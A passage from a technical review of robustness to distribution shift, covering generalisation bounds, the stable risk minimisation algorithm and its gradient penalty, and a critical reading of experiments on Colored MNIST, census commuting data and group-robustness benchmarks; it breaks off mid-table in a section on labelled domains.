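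*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) bounds the effect of both kinds of shift together. It measures total shift by the mutual information between a data point and its environment, which is the average KL divergence of an environment's distribution from the distribution of all environments combined. This quantity is the sum of covariate shift and changes in the rule. The paper assumes that training and test environments come from a common distribution of environments and that the test environments are independent of the training ones, instead of using an expansion function. For a loss between 0 and 1, the probability that a fixed model's test loss differs from its average over environments by at least ε is at most √(shift/2)/ε. With a total shift of 0.005 nats, the chance of a difference of at least 10 percentage points could still be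 as high as 50%.

Dong and colleagues' second result needs only the covariate-shift part, measured on the model's representation, but it adds 2L*/ε to the bound on the probability. Here L* is the lowest average loss that any predictor using the representation could reach. For shape in Colored MNIST, L* is 25%, so the bound is 0.5/ε even without covariate shift. This is at least 1 for rises in the error rate of 50 points or less, so it does not limit their probability. Noisy outcomes therefore weaken this guarantee too, although it does not involve a search over sub-populations.

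Liu and colleagues' theorem also bounds a difference in loss, not the loss itself. In pooled Colored MNIST with α₀ = 0.1 and s(x) = x, the representation that uses neither shape nor colour has the smallest bound of the four, 0.71, although a predictor using it can only guess.

The guarantee requires a loss with an upper limit, which squared error and cross-entropy generally lack. Restricting predicted probabilities to between 1% and 99% caps the cross-entropy at 4.61 nats, but the bound scales with this cap. With a DS of 0.05, the bound allows the loss to rise by 1.02 nats, which is more than the total loss of 0.69 nats from giving both labels a probability of 50%.

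The theorem uses exact expected losses and the exact DS of the training distribution. A guarantee for a model trained on a finite sample would need extra terms for the errors in estimating both. The error in DS is harder to control because the search for the worst sub-population uses the same data. The algorithm also minimises an approximation of the penalty, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its convergence and generalisation error are hard to analyse.

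### A bound based on the maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) leads to a similar bound without the detour through total variation. Fix an input and treat the loss as a function of the outcome alone. If this function belongs to the kernel's function space, its expected value is its inner product with the mean embedding of the outcome. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of rule can then alter the expected loss by at most

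(norm of the loss function) × (MMD between the two rules at that input).

If the norm is at most B at every input, the average gap is at most B times the square root of the average squared MMD. An expansion function can again bound that average in terms of the largest squared MMD among sub-populations.

Park and Muandet (2020), in *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings*, rigorously define the embeddings this argument needs and show how to estimate them by regression. Moskvichev and colleagues let the analyst choose the input distribution to average over, which could be the target's. They assume a characteristic kernel on the outcomes, but the bound needs only a kernel whose function space contains the loss.

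For a yes-or-no outcome, a kernel that equals 1 for matching outcomes and 0 otherwise can make the bound exact. When colour's error rate rises from 15% to 90%, the MMD is √2 × 0.75, or 1.06. The error loss is 0 or 1, so its norm is 1 and the bound is also 1.06. Subtracting a half from the loss leaves the gap unchanged but reduces the norm to 0.71, which lowers the bound to 0.75, the true rise. The KL route gives a bound of 0.87, or 0.84 with Pinsker's inequality.

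This does not solve the problem of noise. If a predictor follows a feature that is wrong in a share e of cases, and e is at least α₀, its error rate on those cases is 100%. The largest gap is therefore at least 1 − e, and adding back the training error e gives at least 100%.

For numerical outcomes, the choice of kernel determines which losses the bound covers. A Gaussian kernel's space contains only bounded functions, so it excludes the squared error. The space of the polynomial kernel (1 + ab)² includes the squared error, with a norm of f² + 1 for a prediction of f. With this kernel, the bound grows with the size of the predictions, and the MMD reflects only changes in the outcome's mean and variance, which are all that the expected squared error depends on for a given prediction.

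Researchers have used the same product of a norm and a distance in DRO. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, showed that minimising the worst loss over all distributions within a given MMD of the training data is roughly equivalent to penalising the norm. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) uses the norm of the loss to control sampling error, drawing on the fact that estimates of mean embeddings converge at a rate independent of dimension. These results apply to the MMD between joint distributions, so they don't separate a change in the rule from covariate shift.

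An experiment in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows such a guarantee failing when the test data shift beyond the assumed limit. The model was robust to shifts up to an MMD of 0.5. As the experimenters perturbed the test data more, the loss began to exceed the theoretical bound roughly when the estimated MMD passed 0.5.

The abstract of Liu's 2022 preprint does not give the form of its bounds on the generalisation gap, but a bound like the one above would suit DIL-MMD.

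### The expansion function with labelled environments

Ye and colleagues designed the expansion function for classification with labelled environments. For each class, they compare a feature's distribution between every pair of environments and call the largest distance the feature's variation. Their learnability condition requires a feature's variation across all environments, including unseen ones, to be at most s(v), where s is the expansion function and v is the feature's variation across the training environments.

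They condition the feature on the outcome, whereas DS conditions the outcome on the features. A larger share of blurred photographs therefore counts as variation, because it changes what images of the same class look like. The resulting bounds cover the whole rise in the worst environment's loss, including the part due to covariate shift. The bounds assume the classes are equally common in every environment, and need an extra term otherwise.

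With total variation as the distance, Ye and colleagues prove that Colored MNIST has a linear expansion function. Its slope is the range of colour's error rates over all environments divided by the range over the training environments. Colour doesn't match the label in 20% and 10% of the images in the two training environments and in 90% at test time, so the slope is 0.8/0.1 = 8. Shape has no variation, however noisy the labels are, because the noise is the same in every environment. Variation therefore ranks shape as more stable than colour, which DS over the full sub-population set fails to do reliably. However, this ranking requires labelled environments, and calculating the slope requires knowing the test environment.

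Their definition also requires features to be informative, meaning that a feature's distribution differs sufficiently between classes in every training environment. To see why this is needed, they trained thousands of models on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, and measured the variation of about two million features. Some uninformative features hardly varied across the training styles but varied considerably once the unseen style was included, so no expansion function could cover all features. An expansion function did exist for features with an informativeness of at least 0.15, and a higher threshold allowed a flatter function. Finding these functions required data from the unseen style, so nobody could have used this method to determine in advance whether the problem was learnable.

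If the model's final layer is linear, the rise in loss is at most a constant times s(variation), where the variation is the maximum over all linear combinations of the model's features. The bound uses combinations because each feature can have the same distribution in two environments while their joint distribution differs. For a general final layer with d features, Ye and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, proportional to s(variation) raised to the power a²/(a + d)². The number a describes how quickly the features' densities and their Fourier transforms fall off. If a = d, the power is 1/4, so s(variation) must fall by a factor of 16 to halve the bound.

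They also prove a lower bound. For a broad class of expansion functions, they construct a learnable problem in which the best classifier with a given variation has a rise of at least a constant times s(variation). The problem has one stable feature and one whose relation to the label varies more at test time than in training. A classifier that uses the second feature even a little does worse at test time. Any general guarantee must therefore depend on s. The upper bounds use total variation and the lower bound uses a symmetric version of the KL divergence, so they do not match exactly. Like Liu and colleagues' theorem, all these bounds leave out sampling error. *HYPO* (2024) later adopted the framework to argue that reducing the variation within each class is critical for generalising to new environments.

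Ye and colleagues use the theory to choose between trained models, without treating the bound as a certificate of performance. They subtract a multiple of the average feature variation from each model's validation accuracy and select the model with the highest result. The right multiple depends on the unknown expansion function, so they estimate the multiple from how widely accuracy and variation differ among the better models. Compared with selecting by validation accuracy alone, this raised average accuracy in unseen environments on three image benchmarks, from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on VLCS.

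## How is a predictor trained to be stable across sub-populations?

Choosing among finished models, as Ye and colleagues do, only helps if one of them is already stable. Liu and colleagues build stability into the training itself. Their algorithm, stable risk minimisation (SRM), starts from a constrained problem:

minimise the average training loss, subject to DS(α₀) ≤ δ.

Here DS is the distributional stability of the model's representation Φ, and δ is the most instability the analyst will accept. Such a constraint is hard to enforce with gradient descent, so SRM replaces it with a penalty:

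minimise the average training loss + λ · DS(α₀).

A larger λ favours stability over a low average loss. The penalized and constrained problems do not always have the same solutions. In the exact calculation for Colored MNIST with α₀ = 0.1, no value of λ made shape alone the best of the four representations. But the constrained problem selects shape if δ is between 1.39 and 1.75 nats, because that limit rules out colour and the combination of both features, and shape predicts better than neither. The penalty never selects shape because using neither feature lowers DS more for each unit of added loss. Compared with using both features, shape alone lowers DS by 0.36 nats and raises the loss by 0.21, whereas using neither lowers DS by 1.06 and raises the loss by 0.34.

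The analyst also has to choose λ. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues tuned the methods on validation data from the same mixture as the training data, based on performance in the worse of the two known sub-populations. This requires source labels for the validation data, although training does not need them.

### Two alternating players

DS is a maximum over sub-populations, so the penalised problem is a game. One player, the variation explorer, picks the sub-population Q whose prediction rule differs most from the rule in the whole training distribution P. The other, the stable learner, changes the model to reduce the average loss plus λ times that difference. SRM alternates between them:

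1. It starts with the raw inputs as the representation, Φ(X) = X.
2. The explorer searches for the least stable sub-population under the current representation.
3. The learner trains the model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with that sub-population fixed.
4. The explorer searches again with the new representation, and the cycle repeats.

### The variation explorer

The explorer compares the two rules as described earlier, using one model, f_tr, fitted to all the data and another, f_q, fitted to the weighted sub-population. In classification, a data point's score, g, is the log-ratio of the probabilities that they give to its actual label:

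g = log( probability under f_q / probability under f_tr ).

In regression, the score is the squared error of f_tr minus that of f_q, each scaled by its model's noise variance. In both cases, a high score means that the sub-population's model explains the point better than the overall model does. The regression score omits the term for the ratio of noise levels. That term is the same for every point, so omitting it changes the total but not which points get the most weight in a given step. If the noise in the sub-population has half the standard deviation of the noise overall, the total is too low by log 2, or 0.69 nats.

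With the scores fixed, the explorer chooses weights w to solve

maximise Σ wᵢgᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ = 1 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1/(α₀n).

The solution gives the maximum weight to the α₀ share of the data with the highest scores, just as the worst-loss calculation does for the highest losses. Under any other weighting, some point has less than the maximum weight while a lower-scoring point has some weight, so moving weight from the lower-scoring point to the higher-scoring one raises the total.

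Suppose colour agrees with the label in eight of ten images, and α₀ = 0.2, so no weight can exceed 0.5. Each model has a single parameter, the probability that colour and label agree, which is 80% for f_tr. If f_q starts at 60%, the two images in which colour contradicts the label each score log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, and the other eight each score log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The explorer puts a weight of 0.5 on each contradicting image.

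The explorer then refits f_q to the new weights, recalculates the scores and chooses the weights again, while f_tr stays the same. In the example, the refitted f_q gives agreement a probability of zero. The two selected images now score log(1/0.2) = 1.61, which is the highest possible total for this α₀, so the search ends.

In classification, both steps raise the same total or leave it unchanged, provided f_q is the best fit under the log loss. The explorer can therefore alternate between them and avoid bi-level optimisation, which would require calculating how each change in the weights alters the refitted model. But the search can stop at a total that is far from the highest one, depending on where f_q starts:

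| Starting probability of agreement in f_q | Score if colour agrees | Score if colour contradicts | Images selected | Final total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.29 | 0.69 | the two contradicting ones | 1.61 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | no preference | 0 |
| 90% | 0.12 | −0.69 | two agreeing ones | 0.22 |

In the middle row, both models start out identical, as they do when all the weights are equal. Every score is then zero, so every choice of weights is equally good, and the search makes no progress if the weights stay equal. Starting from unequal weights avoids this, but may lead to the result in the last row. If the search begins with two images picked at random, colour agrees with the label in both images for 28 of the 45 possible pairs. The search would therefore end at 0.22 nats about 62% of the time, making colour look much more stable than it is. Running the search from several starting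 points and keeping the highest total would reduce this risk. Liu and colleagues do not specify how f_q or the weights start.

### The stable learner

Once the explorer has found a sub-population, the learner has to reduce the difference between the best-fitting prediction rules in P and Q. This difference depends on the model's parameters in a complicated way, because changing the representation changes both rules. Liu and colleagues avoid fitting the two rules separately by using an approximation from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Maximal Invariant Predictor* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020).

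Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, and let R_P and R_Q be its average losses in the whole population and in the sub-population. The approximation treats each rule as the current model after one gradient step of size t on the corresponding loss. The parameters are then θ − t∇R_P for the whole population and θ − t∇R_Q for the sub-population. The KL divergence is the extra log loss in Q from using the overall rule instead of Q's own, so

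KL ≈ R_Q(θ − t∇R_P) − R_Q(θ − t∇R_Q).

For a small step in any direction v, the loss changes approximately linearly:

R_Q(θ − tv) ≈ R_Q(θ) − t v·∇R_Q.

Applying this to both terms cancels R_Q(θ) and leaves

KL ≈ t (∇R_Q − ∇R_P)·∇R_Q.

The penalty is therefore large when Q's gradient is large and the overall gradient points in a different direction. The learner minimises R_P plus λ times the product of gradients. SRM drops the constant t because it only rescales λ. Without t, the penalty is no longer in nats.

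Koyama and Yamaguchi derived the approximation for labelled environments. Its average over the environments is t times the variance of their gradients, which is zero if every environment would change the model in the same way. On Colored MNIST, their method reached 62.0% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 59.2% for IRM and 17.2% for ERM. On an extended version of the task, accuracy levelled off only when λ was around 10,000, so a suitable λ for such a penalty can be far from 1.

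### A reversed sign

Liu and colleagues' paper subtracts the gradients in the opposite order, writing the product as (∇R_P − ∇R_Q)·∇R_Q in both the approximation and the learner's objective. The paper defines R as the average prediction error, and for that R the derivation above gives the opposite sign. The discrepancy would remain even if R were a quantity to maximise, because both factors would change sign and their product would stay the same.

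The order matters, as an example shows. Suppose Y = S + V + noise in 75% of the data and Y = S − V + noise in the other 25%, where S and V are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Ordinary training predicts S + 0.5V. Assume the explorer has found the minority and the loss is half the squared error. If b is the coefficient of V, the gradient of the loss with respect to b is b − 0.5 in the whole population and b + 1 in the minority. The correct penalty is 1.5(b + 1), which makes the learner's best coefficient 0.5 − 1.5λ instead of the 0.5 + 1.5λ that results from the printed order.

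| λ | Coefficient of V, derived order | Coefficient of V, printed order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 3.5 |

In the derived order, λ = 1/3 sets the coefficient of V, whose relation to Y is unstable, to 0 and keeps the coefficient of S at its correct value of 1. The part of the minority's loss that is not due to noise falls from 1.125 to 0.5. In the printed order, the same λ doubles the coefficient of V, and that part of the loss rises to 2. The paper alone does not show which order the experiments used, but anyone implementing SRM from its formulas should reverse the printed order.

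### How the approximation differs from DS

Even with the correct sign, the learner does not minimise DS itself. If S and V are separate features in the representation, b belongs to the final predictor. The exact DS then does not depend on b, but the gradient penalty does, because it treats all parameters alike. The penalty therefore discourages reliance on V without requiring the representation to discard it. Koyama and Yamaguchi note that their method has no explicit representation either, so one cannot tell from it which invariant feature a trained model uses.

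The example also shows that the penalty can push the model too far. At λ = 1 the model fits the minority perfectly, and at λ = 2 it goes past the minority's own coefficient of −1. The penalty is then negative, which a KL divergence cannot be. The penalty can be negative because a fixed-size step on the overall loss may lower the loss in Q more than a step on Q's own loss does. Koyama and Yamaguchi's version is a variance, so it cannot be negative, but SRM loses this property by applying the formula to a single sub-population.

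With other data, the learner's objective may have no minimum. In a second example, from Koyama and Yamaguchi, Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals ε times Y plus noise, where ε depends on the environment. X₁ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. Let ε be 1 in 75% of the data and −1 in the rest, and let Q be that remaining 25%. Suppose the predictor gives X₁ and X₂ the same coefficient, c. For large c, the mean squared error grows like 5c², while the penalty in its correct order falls like −12c². If λ is above about 0.42, increasing c lowers the objective without limit, although the predictions become arbitrarily bad. The linear approximation fails here because the gradients are too large. A limited number of training steps, or a new sub-population from the explorer, may stop c from growing very large. Averaging the penalty over Q and the rest of the data, weighted by their shares, would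 turn it back into a variance and remove the problem.

A variance penalty can still distort the coefficient of an invariant feature. Koyama and Yamaguchi show that in this example the variance of the gradients is zero only for the predictor 2X₁, which has twice the correct coefficient. The gradient for the coefficient of X₂ changes with ε unless the prediction error is uncorrelated with Y, and a predictor that uses only X₁ meets that condition only when its coefficient is 2. Their objective therefore uses the average loss after one further gradient step, whose size they can also optimise, and this step brings the coefficient back to 1. SRM's objective uses the average loss without such a step.

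Because training alternates between the learner and the explorer, it could also move back and forth without settling. In Colored MNIST with α₀ = 0.1, the worst sub-population for a representation based on colour consists of images whose colour contradicts the label. If the learner responds by switching to shape, the explorer can next select the images whose shape contradicts the label, which pushes the model away from shape. Liu and colleagues do not prove that training converges, and they suggest developing approximations with stronger guarantees.

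### Computational cost

The explorer's search takes little compute because it works on the representation and does not retrain the whole model. The compute it needs is proportional to N·d·T, where N is the number of data points, d is the number of features in the representation and T is the number of iterations. Liu and colleagues use a linear model for f_q and run a 50-iteration search once every 20 epochs, which averages 2.5 iterations per epoch.

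The SRM paper compares its method with adversarial training, a form of DRO that searches for harmful changes to the inputs themselves. Adversarial training requires computation proportional to N·D·T_a, where D is the number of input variables and T_a is the number of steps used to alter each input. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, D is about 150,000. Using a representation with 512 features instead would make this product about 300 times smaller for the same number of iterations. SRM's explorer leaves the inputs unchanged and only reweights existing data points.

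The formula for the explorer does not include the learner's extra computation. The penalty contains gradients, so minimising it requires second derivatives of the loss. Standard software can calculate the necessary products without storing the full matrix of second derivatives, but each update still takes more computation than in ordinary training.

The penalty also requires accurate gradients, which is a problem for large datasets. Neural networks usually train on small random batches, whose gradients are noisy. With α₀ = 0.1, a batch of 100 points contains only about ten from the selected sub-population. The penalty includes the squared length of Q's gradient, which noise increases on average even if the true gradient is zero. Koyama and Yamaguchi had the same problem with their variance penalty. They trained on the full dataset at every step because smaller batches did not produce a good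 invariant predictor, and this kept them from applying the method to larger image collections such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

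## What have the experiments shown?

Liu and colleagues tested SRM in three small experiments, two with simulated data and one with census records, each with about 2,000 training points. In the simulations, they compared it with ERM, a version of DRO that used the same α₀, two methods that infer environments from the data (EIIL and KerHRM), and IRM, which received the true environment labels.

### Regression with a reversed correlation

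The first simulation has five invariant features, S₁ to S₅, and five other features that play no part in producing the outcome:

Y = ½S₁ − S₂ + S₃ − ½S₄ + S₅ + S₁S₂S₃ + noise.

Every method fits a linear model, which cannot reproduce the product S₁S₂S₃, so a spurious feature can help reduce the remaining error in training.

Liu and colleagues created the spurious correlation by generating many points and keeping each one with probability |r|^(−5·|Y − sign(r)·V|), where V is one of the five other features. Most of the surviving points have V close to Y if r is positive and close to −Y if r is negative. A larger |r| makes the selection stricter. A point with |Y − sign(r)·V| = 1 survives 13% of the time when r = 1.5 and 62% of the time when r = −1.1.

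The training data combine 2,000 points with a positive r₁ and 200 points with r = −1.1. The six test datasets have r between −1.9 and −2.9, so V is negatively related to Y, and much more strongly than in the training minority. This table gives the average error over the six test datasets:

| Method | r₁ = 1.5 | r₁ = 1.9 | r₁ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.65 ± 0.11 | 3.16 ± 0.21 | 3.24 ± 0.17 |
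| DRO | 1.84 ± 0.14 | 1.97 ± 0.26 | 2.02 ± 0.42 |
| EIIL | 1.76 ± 0.40 | 2.04 ± 0.60 | 1.84 ± 0.35 |
| KerHRM | 1.83 ± 0.35 | 1.66 ± 0.47 | 1.57 ± 0.50 |
| IRM with true labels | 1.68 ± 0.20 | 1.78 ± 0.13 | 1.96 ± 0.28 |
| SRM | 1.29 ± 0.34 | 1.32 ± 0.22 | 1.38 ± 0.28 |

ERM's error rises as the majority's correlation gets stronger, while SRM's hardly changes. For each r₁, SRM's error on its worst test dataset was lower than any other method's average error. But the six test datasets are so similar that they add little independent evidence. For a given method, the standard deviation of the error across them was at most 0.15.

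These tests go beyond the sub-population set, which with α₀ = 0.1 allows points of any kind to become at most ten times as common as in training. Training points with a large Y and V close to −Y come almost entirely from the minority, which makes up one eleventh of the data. Such points are even more common in the test datasets than in the minority, so they are more than eleven times as common at test time as in training.

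Liu and colleagues intended the rule for Y given S to be the same everywhere in their simulation, but their selection changes it slightly. V is centred on zero, so it rarely matches an extreme Y, and the selection drops those points more often. Very strict selection shrinks the average outcome for a given S towards zero by about 5% if the noise variance is 0.1, as in the paper's main text, and by about a third if it is 1.0, as in the appendix. The distortion is similar in the training majority and the test data, so it probably explains little of the difference between the methods.

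The table also has no result for a linear model fitted to S alone, so we cannot tell how much of SRM's error of 1.29 is unavoidable for a linear model.

### Classification with a reversed attribute

In the second simulation, the label Y and a spurious attribute A are each +1 or −1. The input contains d invariant features, each equal to Y plus noise, and d spurious features, each equal to A plus much weaker noise. In half of the 2,000 training points, A equals Y 90% of the time. In the other half, it does so 75% or 80% of the time, depending on the setting. In the test data, A is always the opposite of Y. The model is a two-layer neural network. Its test accuracy, in per cent, was:

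| Method | 75%, d = 5 | 75%, d = 10 | 80%, d = 5 | 80%, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.8 ± 3.9 | 57.3 ± 2.6 | 36.4 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 3.0 |
| DRO | 45.2 ± 2.1 | 61.1 ± 2.8 | 42.7 ± 2.2 | 61.6 ± 2.2 |
| EIIL | 54.4 ± 5.8 | 45.1 ± 4.9 | 57.1 ± 5.0 | 40.6 ± 5.6 |
| KerHRM | 63.6 ± 18.2 | 65.9 ± 20.5 | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 67.4 ± 13.9 |
| IRM with true labels | 46.7 ± 4.6 | 52.9 ± 5.8 | 38.6 ± 4.7 | 44.8 ± 5.6 |
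| SRM | 71.6 ± 6.6 | 68.4 ± 5.2 | 70.3 ± 7.3 | 69.7 ± 6.1 |

SRM had the highest average in every setting. Its lead over KerHRM was 8 percentage points in the first column but only 2 to 4 points in the others. SRM's results also varied far less than KerHRM's, and this consistency is its clearer advantage.

A model that used only the invariant features could probably reach an accuracy of 77% with d = 5 and 85% with d = 10. These figures assume that the noise in those features has a standard deviation of 3.0. The paper gives 3.0 as the variance, which would allow 90% and 97%, but ERM's test accuracy suggests that the experiment used it as the standard deviation. With d = 5 and A equal to Y in 75% of the second half, ERM got 39% of the test points right. The best classifier for the training distribution, which uses A, would get about 38% if 3.0 is the standard deviation and about 76% if it is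 the variance.

By this measure, SRM came within 6 points of the ceiling with d = 5 but fell 17 points short with d = 10. A model that ignored A would be about equally accurate in training and at test. SRM's accuracy fell from 78.1% in training to 71.6% at test with d = 5, and from 86.9% to 68.4% with d = 10, which suggests that the d = 10 model still relied considerably on A.

Unlike in the regression, the test distribution in this experiment belongs to the sub-population set. The test data consist entirely of points whose attribute and label are opposed. Such points make up 17.5% of the training data in the 75% setting and 15% in the 80% setting, so with α₀ = 0.15 they form a permitted sub-population in both. The experiment therefore does not test the claim that stability helps with distributions outside the set, and DRO's guarantee also applies.

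Ordinary overfitting explains part of the apparent failure under distribution shift. With d = 5 in the 75% setting, ERM was wrong on 8.3% of the training points. Even if all these errors were on opposed points, ERM would have been right on about 53% of the opposed training points, compared with 38.8% of the opposed test points. The opposed training and test points come from the same distribution, so at least 14 percentage points of the difference must come from fitting the roughly 350 opposed points in the training sample.

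The simulation also has only one arrangement of roles, in which A is always the spurious attribute. SRM uses only the pooled data, so the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues applies to it. Its good results in this simulation should therefore carry over to practice only if this arrangement is the usual one there.

### Varying the minimum mass

In the same classification experiment, SRM's accuracy held up when α₀ was between 0.05 and 0.17 but not when it was lower. Liu and colleagues had expected SRM to work as long as α₀ did not exceed the true share of opposed points, about 0.17.

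The range has this upper end because the explorer can select a sub-population of only opposed points, which best exposes the reliance on A, only if α₀ is at most 0.175. With a smaller α₀, it can still select only opposed points but concentrates on fewer of them, as few as 20 if α₀ is 0.01. A model fitted to 20 points can differ from the overall model by chance alone, and the learner would then train against noise.

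Liu and colleagues chose α₀ knowing the minority's true share, an obvious objection that these results partly answer. In this simulation, at least, a guess of about a third of the true share would have done almost as well. DRO also had this advantage, and KerHRM was given the true number of clusters. Liu and colleagues report no similar sweep for the regression, where the test data lie outside the set.

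DRO's accuracy fluctuated as α₀ changed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to test distributions that fall outside DRO's uncertainty set, but the test distribution is inside it for every α₀ up to 0.175. Noise may be the better explanation, because the invariant features are very noisy here. Many of the points with the highest losses therefore have unlucky noise, and the proportion that do depends on α₀.

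### Spread and tuning

The paper does not state how many runs the ± figures are based on. If they are standard deviations over independent runs, SRM's advantage over ERM, DRO and IRM in the classification experiment is clear even with three or four runs. The comparison with KerHRM needs many more. Each method would need about 24 runs for the 8-point lead to equal two standard errors, and nearly 300 for the 2.5-point lead at d = 10. In the regression with r₁ = 2.3, each would need about 37.

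Tuning may have mattered more. Liu and colleagues do not define the two sub-populations they used for tuning in the classification task, but their reported share of 0.17 for the smaller one matches the share of opposed points. If the smaller sub-population did consist of those points, the validation score effectively measured accuracy on a sample from the test distribution. All the methods compared could benefit from this, but a user without labels could not tune this way.

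IRM may also have been at a disadvantage. With d = 10 it did worse than ERM, even though it had the true labels. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights only up to 10, whereas the related penalty of Koyama and Yamaguchi needed a weight of around 10,000 on an extended version of Colored MNIST. The right weight depends on the data, so 10 may have been enough, but a wider search would have made the comparison more convincing. The paper does not report the weight λ used for SRM.

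Liu and colleagues have published their code. It could settle several of these questions, including the order of the gradients in the penalty.

### Commuting times in other states

The third experiment uses ACSTravelTime, a dataset of 1,428,642 people in the 50 US states. The task is to predict from 16 features whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 people from Massachusetts, used the rest of that state's data for validation and tested on the other 49 states. They replaced KerHRM with HRM because KerHRM's code was too slow for so much data. They left out IRM because the training data came from one state and had no labels dividing it further.

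SRM had the best average position on two measures, accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted long commutes that are correct with the share of actual long commutes that the model finds. Its accuracy also varied less between states than that of the other methods, with most states near the upper end. The results appear only in plots, with no numbers in the text, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

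This is the most realistic of the three tests, because nobody designed the shift to suit a method. It is also the hardest to interpret. States differ both in who lives there and in how long similar people travel, and average accuracy combines the two effects. The generalisation theorem covers only the difference in how long similar people travel. A state lies outside the sub-population set only if some combination of features and outcome is more than 1/α₀ times as common there as in Massachusetts. Liu and colleagues do not check whether any state meets this condition, and their description of the experiment gives no α₀. Some states very probably do lie outside the set, since 16 features allow many combinations, but how far outside is unknown.

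Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all three experiments are small. They left out the usual large image datasets because they doubt that Y's dependence on X changes much in them.

### Recent tests without group labels

The classification experiment resembles a standard test of group robustness, which means good accuracy in every group rather than on average. Each group usually combines a label with an attribute, and the score is the lowest accuracy in any group. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the attribute is the background. In CelebA, they are hair colour and gender. In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the attribute is the identity group it is about.

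*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that many methods for this problem first infer the groups, then apply an established robust method such as Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, sort such methods by the group labels they use. These are some of the worst-group accuracies they list, in per cent:

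| Method | Use of true group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM with Group DRO | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| EIIL | choosing settings | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| ProME | choosing settings, fitting the last layer | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Group DRO | training, choosing settings | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

XRM infers the groups that Group DRO then uses. All the figures except ProME's come from earlier papers with different protocols, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, methods without group labels for the training data now match or exceed Group DRO trained with them.

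During training, ProME splits the data in two according to how clearly the model's representation of each example matches its own class rather than the other. It applies an invariance penalty across the two halves, then refits the last layer on validation data with true group labels. Most of the improvement comes from the refit. On Waterbirds, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 78.9% before the refit, but after it the versions with and without the penalty scored 90.3% and 90.7%. The source of the labelled data also mattered. Refitting on the training set, whose smallest group has only 56 images, gave 73.8%, compared with 92.5% for the validation set. A method that uses no group labels in training can therefore owe much of its success to labels used elsewhere, so it matters that SRM uses them in validation.

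Waterbirds and CelebA would require a much smaller α₀ than SRM's experiments used, because their smallest training groups make up only 1.2% and 0.9% of the data. In SRM's own simulation, accuracy dropped when α₀ was somewhere below 5%. CelebA's smallest group might still be large enough, though, because it contains 1,387 images.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, use no true group labels in training or model selection. They adapt models such as TabPFN, which was trained on many tables and predicts a new case from labelled examples supplied with it. Their method, DR-TFM, clusters TabPFN's representations within each class. One version treats the clusters as groups and applies Group DRO, changing only 8,320 of the model's parameters.

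In the setting studied, only the proportions of the groups change. With two groups, the rise in average loss equals the change in one group's share times the difference between the two groups' losses. The same formula applies to SRM's classification experiment, where the share of opposed points rises from 17.5% to 100%. If a classifier's error rate is 50 percentage points higher on opposed points than on the others, its overall error rate rises by about 41 percentage points.

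On five tabular datasets, the clustered version of DR-TFM raised TabPFN's average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6%. Each group combines an attribute with a label, so part of such a gain can come from predicting the rarer label more often. In one of the datasets, about 85% of online shopping sessions end without a purchase, so a model that rarely predicts a purchase does badly on both groups of buyers.

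Kim and colleagues also ran a test much like SRM's commuting experiment. They used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, training in one state and testing in another:

| Transfer | TabPFN, worst group | DR-TFM with clustered groups, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% |
| Michigan to Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% |

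The method improved two transfers and worsened the one from Massachusetts, the state on which Liu and colleagues trained all their models. It also lowered worst-group accuracy within Massachusetts, from 77.0% to 70.9%. Results from a single source state may therefore not carry over to others. Each training set had more than 26,000 people, compared with 2,000 in the commuting experiment.

Neither of these 2026 papers cites SRM or compares its own method with it, although Kim and colleagues include 30 other methods. EIIL appears in both papers and in SRM's experiments, but it is a poor basis for an indirect comparison. Its average worst-group accuracy was 17 points above ERM's in the figures that Wang and colleagues list, but 6 points below the ERM-trained neural network's on the five tabular datasets.

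## How does this compare with methods that use labelled domains?

When the training data include the source of each point, nobody has to infer the groups. Domain generalisation means learning from several such sources, called "domains" in this field rather than environments, and then predicting in a new one. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, give the example of sorting blood cells by type. A classifier trained on expert-labelled cells from several patients should work on a new patient's cells without retraining.

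### Features, rules and losses

Most of these methods penalise some difference between the training environments, but they do not all compare the same thing. Some compare the distribution of the features, others the rule for Y given the features, and others the model's losses. Suppose four hospitals use a test to predict an illness, and the model predicts illness for every patient who tests positive:

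| Hospital | Positive tests | Ill, if positive | Ill, if negative | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 30% | 14% |
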